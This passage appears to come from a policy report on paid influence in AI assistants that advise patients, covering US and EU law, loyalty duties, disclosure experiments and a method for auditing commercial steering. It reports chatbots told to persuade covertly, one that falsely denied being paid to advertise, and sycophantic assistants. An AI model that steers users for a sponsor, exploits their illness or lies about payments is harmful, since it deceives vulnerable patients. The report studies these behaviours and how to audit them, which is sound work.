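National bans don't stop patients from seeing foreign marketing. Public Citizen cites a study of three drugs in which American advertisements for one, the bowel medicine tegaserod, were associated with greater use of it in Canada. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug in both countries over concerns about heart safety. A chatbot trained on American advertising could also expose European patients to it, even if no company advertised in Europe.

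### May a seller exploit a patient's vulnerability?

US federal law has no general ban on exploiting a customer's illness. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A subscription that an exhausted patient can't cancel could meet this test. An extra 45 dollars spent on a good sleeve is harder to call a substantial injury to one buyer, although the FTC can add up small losses across many buyers.

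EU law addresses the problem more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. Using the woman's fear of recurrence to sell her the more expensive sleeve and a monthly cream fits this description well. The operator might argue that no employee knew about her fear because only the software processed that information. This defence is weak if the company designed the assistant to ask about customers' worries and use the answers in its sales messages.

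The directive also protects groups that a trader could foresee would be especially vulnerable because of physical or mental infirmity, age or credulity. As under the FTC's test, the regulator considers the average member of the group. The EU's medicines directive bans advertisements for non-prescription medicines from suggesting that someone's health could suffer without the product, except in vaccination campaigns. The ban doesn't cover a compression sleeve, because it is a medical device.

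Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans two relevant uses of AI:

- Deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- Exploiting vulnerability that results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Paying 45 dollars too much for a sleeve probably isn't significant harm. But if the assistant's reassurance leads the woman to order a cream instead of having an infected arm treated, the harm is obvious. For a large company, fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

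The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include illness. Long-term lymphoedema may count as a disability, but a frightening recent scan result does not. A newly diagnosed patient would therefore have to rely mainly on the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, which protects everyone but requires proof of the technique. The ban is also limited by the Act's preamble, under which ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

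Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where the unfair practices directive or data protection law already applies. Article 26 bars platforms from using sensitive data, including health data, to profile people for targeted advertisements. A platform could not profile the woman as a lymphoedema patient and use that profile to advertise the sleeve to her, even with her consent.

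These articles apply to services that store users' material and share it with the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A private answer to one person doesn't easily fit that definition. The woman's protection could therefore depend on whether she asks a marketplace's assistant or a standalone chatbot, even though she is equally vulnerable with either.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so patients cannot rely on the Act yet.

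### May a company buy a recommendation?

For ordinary consumer goods, a company can usually pay for a recommendation if customers can tell that it did. The FTC (2016) treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format hides that it is advertising, even when the claims about the product are true. The EU bans search results that conceal a payment for higher ranking. Under either rule, an assistant that puts the 90-dollar sleeve first because the seller paid for the placement should disclose the payment. But disclosure doesn't make the advice good, and some payments in healthcare are illegal even when disclosed.

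The closest precedent is Practice Fusion, an American company that supplied doctors with patient-record software. In 2016 an opioid maker paid it nearly $1 million to create an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then showed them treatment options, including opioids. The drug maker's marketing staff helped design the alert, which appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion turned it off in 2019.

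Doctors took Practice Fusion's alert for neutral clinical advice. In 2020 the company agreed to pay 145 million dollars to settle criminal and civil investigations. Later that year Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to pay Practice Fusion kickbacks. The payment to Practice Fusion was small compared with the penalty, and a sponsor's line in a system prompt could cost even less. In both cases the software's owner sells influence over advice, and the reader does not see that someone paid for it.

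The main charge relied on the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly pay or receive anything of value for recommending a product or service that Medicare or another federal health programme may pay for. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, has covered compression garments for lymphoedema since January 2024. If Medicare pays for the woman's sleeve, the operator's 10 percent commission could be an illegal kickback. If she buys it herself from a shop that doesn't bill federal programmes, the same commission would usually be ordinary affiliate marketing.

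The statute has exceptions, and prosecutors must prove that the parties acted knowingly and wilfully. An operator that earns commissions on thousands of products may not know which of them a federal programme covers, but a company that sells medical equipment usually will.

Addiction treatment has a stricter rule because brokers used to sell patients with good insurance to treatment centres. The Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018 bans kickbacks for referrals to recovery homes, addiction treatment facilities and laboratories, including when private insurers pay for the services. A violation can bring up to ten years in prison and a $200,000 fine.

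Suppose a man who has survived an overdose asks an assistant to find him a treatment centre. If a centre pays the assistant's operator for each patient it admits, both companies risk prosecution, even if the assistant discloses the fee. A fixed price for a labelled advertisement is less risky because the centre pays the same whether or not it admits him. In *United States v. Schena* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the law can cover payments to marketers who influence doctors' referrals, but that a percentage fee isn't automatically illegal. The marketers in that case had misled doctors about a laboratory's allergy tests, so the court didn't consider what an AI system may recommend directly to a patient.

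### May a company use health data to sell?

The FTC has punished health companies for using patients' data in advertising, even though the US has no general health privacy law. GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs. According to the FTC, the company made lists in 2019 of users who had bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health advertisements. In 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

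BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had promised to keep its users' data private. The FTC alleged that it told Facebook which people had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's ads to similar people. This brought in tens of thousands of new paying customers. Under a 2023 order, BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds and may no longer share health data for advertising.

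Both cases concerned data that a company passed to someone else, often after promising not to. OpenAI says advertisers never receive users' conversations, and the FTC could act if that were false. The cases are less useful against a company that openly uses conversations to select advertisements on its own service, because it has not broken a promise or shared the data.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting health data beyond what it needs to provide the service they requested. The company needs separate consent to share the data and the person's signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue companies that break this law.

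The act covers inferences as well as diagnoses. If software concludes from the woman's shopping that she has had cancer, that conclusion is health data. An operator that marks her account as vulnerable, even to keep advertisements away from her, would therefore be collecting health data. It could argue that the mark is necessary for the service, but that argument would fail if it later used the mark to choose which advertisements she sees.

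EU data protection law treats health data as especially sensitive and usually requires explicit consent before a company uses it for marketing. The Court of Justice interpreted "health data" broadly in *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' order details were health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for someone else. The woman's order for a compression sleeve would probably count too.

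US lawmakers want to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed a broader bill against selling or sharing sensitive personal information, but that the governor vetoed it in 2026.

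### Who advertises when a model writes the words?

Most advertising law assumes that a company decided what the advertisement would say. US drug-advertising rules cover advertisements that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue. A drug company that buys a labelled advertisement is clearly responsible for the text. If it instead pays an AI assistant's operator to have the model favour its drug, it has arguably caused the resulting answers, but it can't check whether each one describes the risks fairly.

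The hardest case is an answer that repeats claims from a lawful advertisement, as many answers did in the Mount Sinai experiment. A drug company could include both benefits and risks in its advertisement, as the FDA requires, but the model could repeat only the benefits. Both companies involved might deny responsibility, the drug company because it didn't write the answer and the assistant's operator because it doesn't make drugs.

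The FTC can act against more of the companies involved. Under its guidance, anyone who participates in deceptive marketing may be liable, and the agency has acted against advertising agencies, retailers and infomercial producers as well as sellers. An operator that takes a sponsor's money and writes the sponsor's name into its system prompt looks like a participant. The case is weaker against an operator whose model happened to repeat a clinic's web page.

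American operators may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. This defence is stronger for an advertisement written by a seller than for a sentence written by the operator's own model.

In *Damgaard* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that information about a medicine can count as advertising even when the person who publishes it is independent of the manufacturer and seller. The case concerned a Danish journalist who had written about a product's health benefits on his website. But EU law defines such advertising by its aim of promoting sales, and a model that repeats marketing from its training data may have no such aim. A court would probably look instead at what the operator intended or knew.

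Experience with social media influencers suggests that enforcement will be difficult. *Wave of 'pharma influencers' sidesteps drug marketing rules* (Koehn, 2025) describes a review of 740 popular posts about drugs. About 80 percent had signs of possible undisclosed promotion, but fewer than 3 percent carried a sponsorship tag. Only about a third mentioned any risks. The researchers could not confirm who had been paid, which is also the central problem with an assistant's answers.

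The researchers expect oversight to be hard because thousands of individual creators promote drugs, while traditional advertising involves a few dozen companies. Assistants would be easier to oversee in that respect, since a few operators serve most users. But their answers are private and differ from user to user, so a regulator can't find misleading ones by scrolling through public posts.

### Which rules cover assistants outside clinical care?

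A patient who asks about a swollen arm has different legal protection depending on whether she asks a clinic or a chatbot. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle records for them. A clinic generally needs her written permission before it uses her records to market other companies' products. HIPAA usually doesn't apply to what she tells a general chatbot, and it doesn't protect copies of her records that she downloads and uploads there herself.

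Some states now regulate what an assistant may claim to be. DLA Piper (2025) describes a California law, AB 489, that forbids AI companies from falsely implying that their system holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. Under this law, an operator could not present an assistant that sells compression sleeves as a lymphoedema nurse, though an assistant that only sounds as knowledgeable and kind as a nurse might still be legal.

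Other rules apply only to AI therapy. Illinois, Nevada and Utah prohibit AI systems from providing therapy independently (MultiState, *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*, 2026). The most relevant advertising law is Utah's HB 452, which restricts advertising during chats and the sharing of chat logs for advertising (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

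Utah's law requires a mental health chatbot to label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. Except when advertising the chatbot itself, the company may not use what the user writes to decide whether to show an advertisement or which product to promote. It also may not use the conversation to tailor how an advertisement is presented. These rules would stop a therapy chatbot from promoting a supplement to a user because they said they were lonely.

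But the law protects users only if the company presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The woman with lymphoedema is asking a shopping assistant about a sleeve, so she would probably have no protection when she tells it that she lies awake at night. Extending Utah's rule to every conversation about health would close this gap, but each operator would then have to decide which conversations are about health, which OpenAI's filter already has difficulty doing.

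### Bills on advertising in chatbots

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Many deal with children, companion chatbots or reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Some bills on advertising could miss paid influence entirely. For example, MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) reports that the state passed a bill in October requiring disclosure when AI-generated material in an advertisement misleads people about the product. The bill covers how a company made an advertisement, but a patient mainly needs to know whether someone paid for the advice.

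Sen. Markey's office has proposed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbots from showing advertisements to minors. Gluck and Fryc list it as having passed committee. It would protect teenagers with eating disorders but not adults who have them. In January his office also asked OpenAI and six other companies whether any commercial agreements would influence how they trained their chatbots. If a sponsor paid for such training, the payment would not be visible in the system prompt or the conversation.

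The AI Advertising Disclosure Act deals with paid influence most directly. One example of the problem in *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from Rep. Magaziner's office, is an answer that favours a drug because of a commercial relationship. The bill, introduced in August, would require operators with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose paid influence clearly, with or before the affected content, and to identify the kind of relationship.

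Applied to the ways the 90-dollar sleeve can reach the woman, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) seems to have these effects:

| How the sleeve reaches her | Would the bill require disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A separate advertisement below the answer | Perhaps not, if it does not affect the answer, but existing law already requires it to be recognisable |
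| A sponsor's instruction in the system prompt | Yes |
| Paid text within the answer | Yes |
| An affiliate link from an outside tool | Yes, apparently even if the operator earns nothing |
| The seller's web page as an unpaid source | No |
| The operator's own sleeve | Probably not, because nobody pays the operator to promote it |

The bill also covers rankings, omissions and training data that a third party has paid for. Each operator would have to keep an up-to-date internal register of its commercial arrangements and let users ask whether any of them had affected an answer. Replies based on the register would be more reliable than replies from the model alone, which may have no record of the payment.

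Users could sue for their actual losses or up to 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the 1,000 dollars for deliberate violations. In the invented case, a commission shifts 200 women to the 90-dollar sleeve and earns the operator an extra 1,800 dollars. If all 200 sued over the missing disclosure and won, the operator could owe them 200,000 dollars, or 600,000 if it acted deliberately. Few would sue, because they would first have to discover the commission.

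Even if the bill passes, it would not require good advice. An operator could disclose its commission on the 90-dollar sleeve and still recommend that sleeve over the equally good one at 45 dollars.

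## What loyalty to the user requires

A person who agrees to shop for the woman with lymphoedema owes her a duty of loyalty, which means putting her interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe such a duty, but scholars disagree about whether the operator of an AI assistant should owe one too.

### What an agent owes

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares human agents with AI systems that buy things. In one example, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not keep the $1,000 difference, because everything gained on the job belongs to the principal.

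If the woman sent a personal shopper to buy her sleeve, the shopper's main obligations would be these:

- **No self-dealing.** The shopper may not secretly keep a 9-dollar commission from the seller.
- **No undisclosed conflict.** If the shopper's brother makes the 90-dollar sleeve, she must know this and agree before the shopper buys it.
- **Candour.** The shopper must tell her what she needs to know to decide, such as that an equally good sleeve costs 45 dollars.
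- **Confidentiality.** The shopper may not use what she says about her cancer for anyone else's benefit, for instance by giving her name to a maker of skin creams.

The user does not have to spell any of this out. The duty of loyalty exists partly because no principal can foresee every way an agent might take advantage.

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds the same item from two sellers, at $425 and $450, and picks the more expensive one because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and never learns that it was available for $25 less. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this purchase looks helpful and harmless. Riedl and Desai therefore want companies to train shopping agents to be loyal as well.

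Loyalty to the user would change the usual order of priority. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instructions from the platform and the developer rank above the user's. A loyal agent would have to treat some of the operator's instructions as invalid, including any instruction to favour a sponsor at the user's expense.

### Who would owe the duty

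A court cannot make software pay damages, as it can a dishonest human agent, so any duty has to fall on a company. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the duty falls on whichever company controls the decision. A retailer that writes a sponsor into the system prompt is responsible for that instruction, and the company that trained the model is responsible for what it rewarded in training.

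Lange describes such a company as a fiduciary, meaning it makes decisions affecting someone who depends on it and cannot easily check its work. It owes the user loyalty, candour, care and good faith. Care includes looking for harms that users cannot see. Good faith means using its power only for purposes the user would expect.

A company takes on these duties when it undertakes to act for the user, and Lange argues that it can do this through the assistant's design as well as by contract. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, whatever its terms of service. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is built for advice or support, encourages people to share personal details, and keeps them coming back for months.

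On this view, a woman who has talked to the same assistant throughout her chemotherapy has a much stronger claim to its loyalty than someone who types "compression sleeve, medium" into a shop's search bar. This is a moral argument that borrows from law, not a description of what courts have decided.

Lange builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who proposed in 2016 that the law treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries" towards their users. In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied a similar idea to assistants that make recommendations and act for people. They thought Balkin's approach could leave companies free to keep collecting data for targeted advertising, so they also wanted to change the business model.

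### Removing the conflict

Aguirre and colleagues argue that an assistant could be more loyal than a doctor because it has no salary or pride of its own to protect. But its owner does have interests, so they would tie the owner's income to people's use of the assistant rather than to what it does for them. A phone maker could include the cost in the price of the phone, or users could pay a subscription.

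Lange takes a similarly strict view. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise it, for example by separating the staff who pursue revenue from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and by letting independent reviewers check the results. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity.

The duty is this strict because biased judgement can't be relied on even when it happens to be right. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she personally profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well. Likewise, an operator that earns commission on the 90-dollar sleeve has a conflict of interest even when that sleeve is the best one for the customer.

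The operator could reduce or remove the conflict in several ways. If it credited the 9 dollars to the buyer, it would have no reason to prefer either sleeve. If it charged every seller the same fixed fee per sale, it would not gain by recommending the more expensive sleeve, but it would still earn money only if she bought one. If it charged a subscription instead, it would not profit from the sale.

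But a subscription gives the operator a reason to keep her subscribed. Lange treats income that depends on engagement or retention as a conflict of interest in itself, so the solution Aguirre and colleagues propose could create the problem that worries Lange. An operator might find that anxious patients renew more often than reassured ones.

Removing commissions also removes the income they bring in. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that loyal assistants might be used mainly by people who can pay for them. This is also the main concern behind the argument that advertising widens access.

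### Permitting it with disclosure and consent

Agency law is less strict than this. A principal can consent to a conflict if the agent discloses the important facts and still treats the principal fairly. This approach treats the woman as an adult who can make her own bargains. She may be glad to use a free assistant that earns a commission, especially if she would have chosen the sponsored product anyway. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act also relies on disclosure, although it would not require her consent.

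Aguirre and colleagues accept disclosure for conflicts that remain, but they don't expect much from it. Companies tend to bury disclosures in terms nobody reads, or repeat them so often that people dismiss them the way they dismiss privacy notices.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount a biased adviser's advice too little, even when they know about the bias. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, because they feel they have given fair warning and expect the listener to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both mechanisms further.

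Suppose an adviser with a hidden commission makes a sleeve sound worth 20 dollars more than it is, and the buyer believes it. If the adviser instead discloses the commission but exaggerates by 40 dollars, and the buyer discounts the claim by 10, she overvalues the sleeve by 30 dollars instead of 20. The disclosure has left her worse off.

The effect on advisers may not carry over to AI, because a model may not feel that it has given fair warning. But the people who write its instructions might, and they could make the sales pitch more aggressive once a label is in place. The finding about buyers applies more directly, since the buyer is human in both cases.

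Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, bias is often unintentional, so a patient who looks for signs of dishonesty may find none. The same is true when an assistant mentions a sponsor's sleeve first but describes it accurately.

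Competition might keep advisers honest instead. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had a reason to promote one jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Clients can eventually check that advice by counting the coins, but a patient whose sleeve works may never find out that a cheaper one would have worked equally well, in which case the operator's reputation doesn't suffer.

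### How people respond to labels in chatbots

Tang and colleagues found that about half of their labelled group didn't notice the label. Hardly anyone clicked on it for more information, and more people asked the chatbot to explain or remove the advertising. *Ads That Talk Back*, a set of slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues about the same experiment, quotes a participant who asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. A label is therefore not enough if the chatbot can contradict it.

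The best test of whether labels change what people choose is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to pick a book from a large online catalogue, using either a search page or one of five AI models. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

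The last column shows how well participants could tell which books the system had promoted. It gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
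| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the true reduction could be between zero and about 12 points. Even at the top of that range, a labelled sales pitch would work much better than an unlabelled top spot on a search page. The content of the model's pitch seems to matter more than whether the product is labelled.

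Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for a dollar. The share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that many had not taken in what the labels meant.

The experiment involved free books, and the sponsored ones were no worse on average. A patient buying a medical product might take a label more seriously, but she might also trust the advice more from the start. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated text about medicine and wellness as more trustworthy than text about finance, and disclaimers did little to reduce their trust. Those disclaimers were general cautions, not notices that someone had paid for the advice.

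Warnings seem especially ineffective at countering the effect of an assistant's warmth. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no significant difference. Telling them it was sycophantic slightly lowered their trust, but they felt just as understood and cared for. A frightened patient could likewise read that the assistant earns commission and still feel that it is on her side.

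A fuller explanation may lower trust more than a warning does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an assistant's manipulative tactics. People who used it trusted the assistant's intentions 0.84 standard deviations less than a control group did, while the warnings about sycophancy lowered trust by less than 0.2. Even after both groups learned what the assistant had been trying to achieve, those who had used the interface rated its advice lower. The two experiments measured trust differently, so the comparison is only approximate, and people who distrust an assistant may still buy what it sells.

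An operator that discloses advertising may lose users' trust. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang in which an advertising disclosure on a product that users had asked for made the AI seem less neutral, which reduced their trust. Ji and colleagues also cite a survey in which 27 percent of US users said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced advertising. A patient who holds back her medical history for this reason may get a sleeve that doesn't fit. Operators can avoid that loss of trust by staying silent, so voluntary disclosure is likely to remain rare.

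Mandatory labels could still improve where ads appear. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, showed people pairs of answers that differed only in the position of an ad. From 18,576 judgements, they gave each of four positions a preference score, with the scores adding up to one.

When the ad had no label, people liked it most late in the answer (0.352), followed by after the answer (0.281). When it had a label, they preferred it after the answer (0.364) to late in the answer (0.252). Leaving ties aside, these scores mean that people choosing between the two positions would pick the one after the answer about 59 percent of the time with a label, but only 44 percent without one. They disliked ads at the front whether or not they were labeled.

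People also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer. A labelling rule could therefore give operators a commercial reason to keep ads out of the advice, which may protect patients more than the label does.

Don Moore, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that conflicts of interest are the real problem and that people should look more at eliminating them. The chatbot experiments support him. Disclosure is a poor substitute for unbiased advice, but it is still worth requiring because regulators, journalists and the most careful patients can use it.

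### Holding a shop's assistant to honest selling

Customers don't expect a shoe shop's staff to recommend the shop across the road, because they know the staff work for the shop. On this view, a shop's AI assistant should tell the truth, answer questions about the shop's products and not pretend to be independent, but it owes customers no loyalty.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a customer asks a company's assistant about a competitor's product. The assistant may decline and offer to describe the company's own similar products. Riedl and Desai point out that the assistant represents the seller, so this is not a breach of loyalty. The same behavior would be a breach if a platform offered the assistant as the user's own shopping agent.

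The argument works well when a woman types a size into a retailer's search bar, but less well when the retailer's assistant asks about her operation, reads her medical records and advises her on her symptoms. She may know that a shop owns the assistant and still reasonably take it for a health adviser. By Lange's test, the retailer has then undertaken to act for her, and displaying its name on the screen doesn't remove the duty.

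The book experiment also weakens the argument, which assumes that customers can protect themselves once they know whom the assistant serves. Most of the people who read a warning in the experiment still chose a sponsored book.

### The objection from shareholders

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen reject the fiduciary model for large online companies. In their 2019 response to Balkin, they argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company gets more attention, data and money from its users. A company can't be loyal to both shareholders and users when its business depends on the conflict between them. They also doubted that anyone could enforce a duty of loyalty to a huge number of users, and feared that lawmakers would adopt it in place of stronger measures.

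A law could require operators to put patients first without making directors betray their shareholders. Directors must obey the law even when that costs shareholders money, and investor-owned hospitals employ doctors who owe loyalty to their patients. But directors would have a strong incentive to interpret such a law as narrowly as possible.

That makes the other two objections harder to answer. Aguirre and colleagues admit that terms such as "best interest" are hard to define in law. They suggest separating clear disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the company a kickback, from cases where the user's wishes are unclear. Lange accepts that companies could adopt a few internal procedures and claim to have met their duty while the conflict remained. Lange also limits the theory to assistants that people rely on over time, and presents it as an addition to regulation.

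A vague promise of loyalty would probably fail in the way Khan and Pozen feared. Specific requirements are easier to enforce, and lawmakers could adopt them without calling anyone a fiduciary.

### Five requirements for selling the sleeve

The assistant should make the same recommendation whether or not a seller pays a commission. Without a commission, an assistant acting for the woman would name the 45-dollar sleeve, so it should also name that one when the other seller is paying. It may recommend the 90-dollar sleeve if that one fits her arm better. It should also let her pay more for a colour she likes, because loyalty means serving her wishes rather than the assistant's idea of thrift. This requirement is easier to meet than Lange's, under which an operator that earns a commission has a conflict of interest even if its answers never change.

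The assistant may use what it knows about her illness to find a product that fits, but never to pressure her or raise the price. It needs to know about her swelling to suggest a size and a level of compression, and about any skin allergy before it suggests a cream. It may not mention her fear of cancer to hurry the sale, or show her a higher price because she has said she is in pain. Confidentiality also limits what it tells the seller, who needs her measurements and address but not the date of her last scan.

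She should learn about any conflict of interest before she chooses. A small "Sponsored" icon does not achieve this. The assistant could write: "We earn 9 dollars if you buy the 90-dollar sleeve and nothing if you buy the other." She could then see which way the advice might lean and by how much, though nobody has tested whether this wording works better than a label. The operator also has to give the model accurate information about its payments so it can answer truthfully if she asks.

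The assistant should name cheaper and free options, including buying nothing. Here, it should mention the 45-dollar sleeve and say that her insurer or clinic may provide one. If she already has a moisturiser that suits her skin, it should tell her that she doesn't need the monthly cream. It needn't list every sleeve, which would only tire her. One suitable cheaper option and one way to avoid paying would usually be enough.

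The assistant should refer the user to a clinician when a purchase won't solve her problem. A compression sleeve won't treat an infection or a blood clot, so new swelling needs an examination first, even if the operator loses the sale. An operator that owns a clinic may instead be tempted to recommend a paid visit she doesn't need. The assistant should avoid that too, and tell her that she can call the team that treated her cancer.

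Supporters of the different positions would accept different amounts of this. The entries below are inferences from their arguments, since they did not write about compression sleeves.

| Requirement | Remove the conflict | Disclose it and get consent | Honest selling by a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation without the payment | Yes | Yes, unless she knowingly agrees otherwise | No |
| Illness used only to fit the product | Yes | Yes, because pressure undermines consent | Partly: no deception, but the shop sets its prices |
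| Conflict stated before the choice | Yes, for any that remains | Yes | Yes, it must be clear whom the assistant serves |
| Cheaper, free and no-purchase options | Yes | Yes, as part of candour | Only truthful answers, with no need to mention rivals |
| Referral to a clinician | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least when silence would mislead her |

Khan and Pozen object to the fiduciary duty, not to protecting users, so they could accept all five as ordinary legal rules. They would probably also want limits on the business model.

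The sharpest disagreement is over a shop that sells only the 90-dollar sleeve. Honest selling allows its assistant to stay silent about the 45-dollar one next door. That seems acceptable if the assistant only helps people search the shop's catalogue. Once it advises a customer about her arm, it should at least tell her that it has compared only the shop's products and that there may be cheaper sleeves elsewhere.

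## How an assistant's loyalty can be audited

If an assistant recommends the 90-dollar sleeve to a woman with lymphoedema, nobody can tell from her conversation alone whether the commission made a difference, because the assistant might have recommended that sleeve anyway. An auditor needs to compare many conversations that differ only in whether there is a commission. A patient organisation, a journalist or a university team could do much of this with ordinary accounts and some programming.

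### The paired test

The auditor writes a request for a compression sleeve in a stated size and pressure. They send it once when the operator earns a commission on the 90-dollar sleeve and once when it doesn't, and record which sleeve the assistant recommends. After many such pairs, they calculate:

steering effect = share recommending the sponsored option with payment − share recommending it without payment

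In the Mount Sinai experiment with drug advertisements, these shares were 47.6 and 35 percent, so the effect was 12.6 percentage points. Subtracting the second share matters because a model may have good reasons to choose the advertised drug some of the time.

To find out whether illness makes steering worse, the auditor repeats both versions with one extra sentence. Half the requests say "I had treatment for breast cancer last year", and the other half say "I moved house last year", so that the messages are about equally long. The same sleeves must suit both users, or the assistant would have a medical reason to treat them differently. The results might look like this:

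| User | Without payment | With payment | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Had breast cancer | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The two effects differ by 8 points, which is the extra steering that comes with the illness. Comparing only the two shares with payment would give 13 points, but 5 of those appear even when nobody pays. A negative difference would mean that the assistant steers ill users less than others. The auditor should publish all four shares, because the difference could also be zero if the assistant steers everyone equally heavily.

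### How many conversations are enough

Models answer the same question differently from one time to the next, so a small test can miss real steering. For two separate groups of responses, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares without and with payment. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80 percent. For a rise from 35 to 47.6 percent, n is about 236.

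An audit needs about 1,000 responses in each of the four conditions to detect the 8-point difference in the table, because that difference is smaller than the steering effect itself and combines the random errors of all four shares. An audit with 236 responses per condition could therefore detect steering but would probably miss that patients are steered more than others.

The formula also assumes that responses are independent, but ten answers to the same medical case tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.3, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many responses, or about 873 per condition. Testing every case both with and without payment reduces this number somewhat. But payment may affect some cases much more than others, as the drug advertisements did, so adding new cases helps more than repeating old ones. Models from the same developer may also behave alike, in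 which case twelve of them provide less evidence than twelve unrelated models.

A small test can miss rare failures in a filter that should keep advertisements away from patients. An auditor who sees no advertisements in 300 sensitive conversations can't rule out a rate of about 1 percent, because at that rate there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 conversations to make the chance of a miss that low. The auditor should also hold ordinary shopping conversations on the same accounts, because an account that never gets advertisements would pass the test even if the filter didn't work.

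### Testing without the payment

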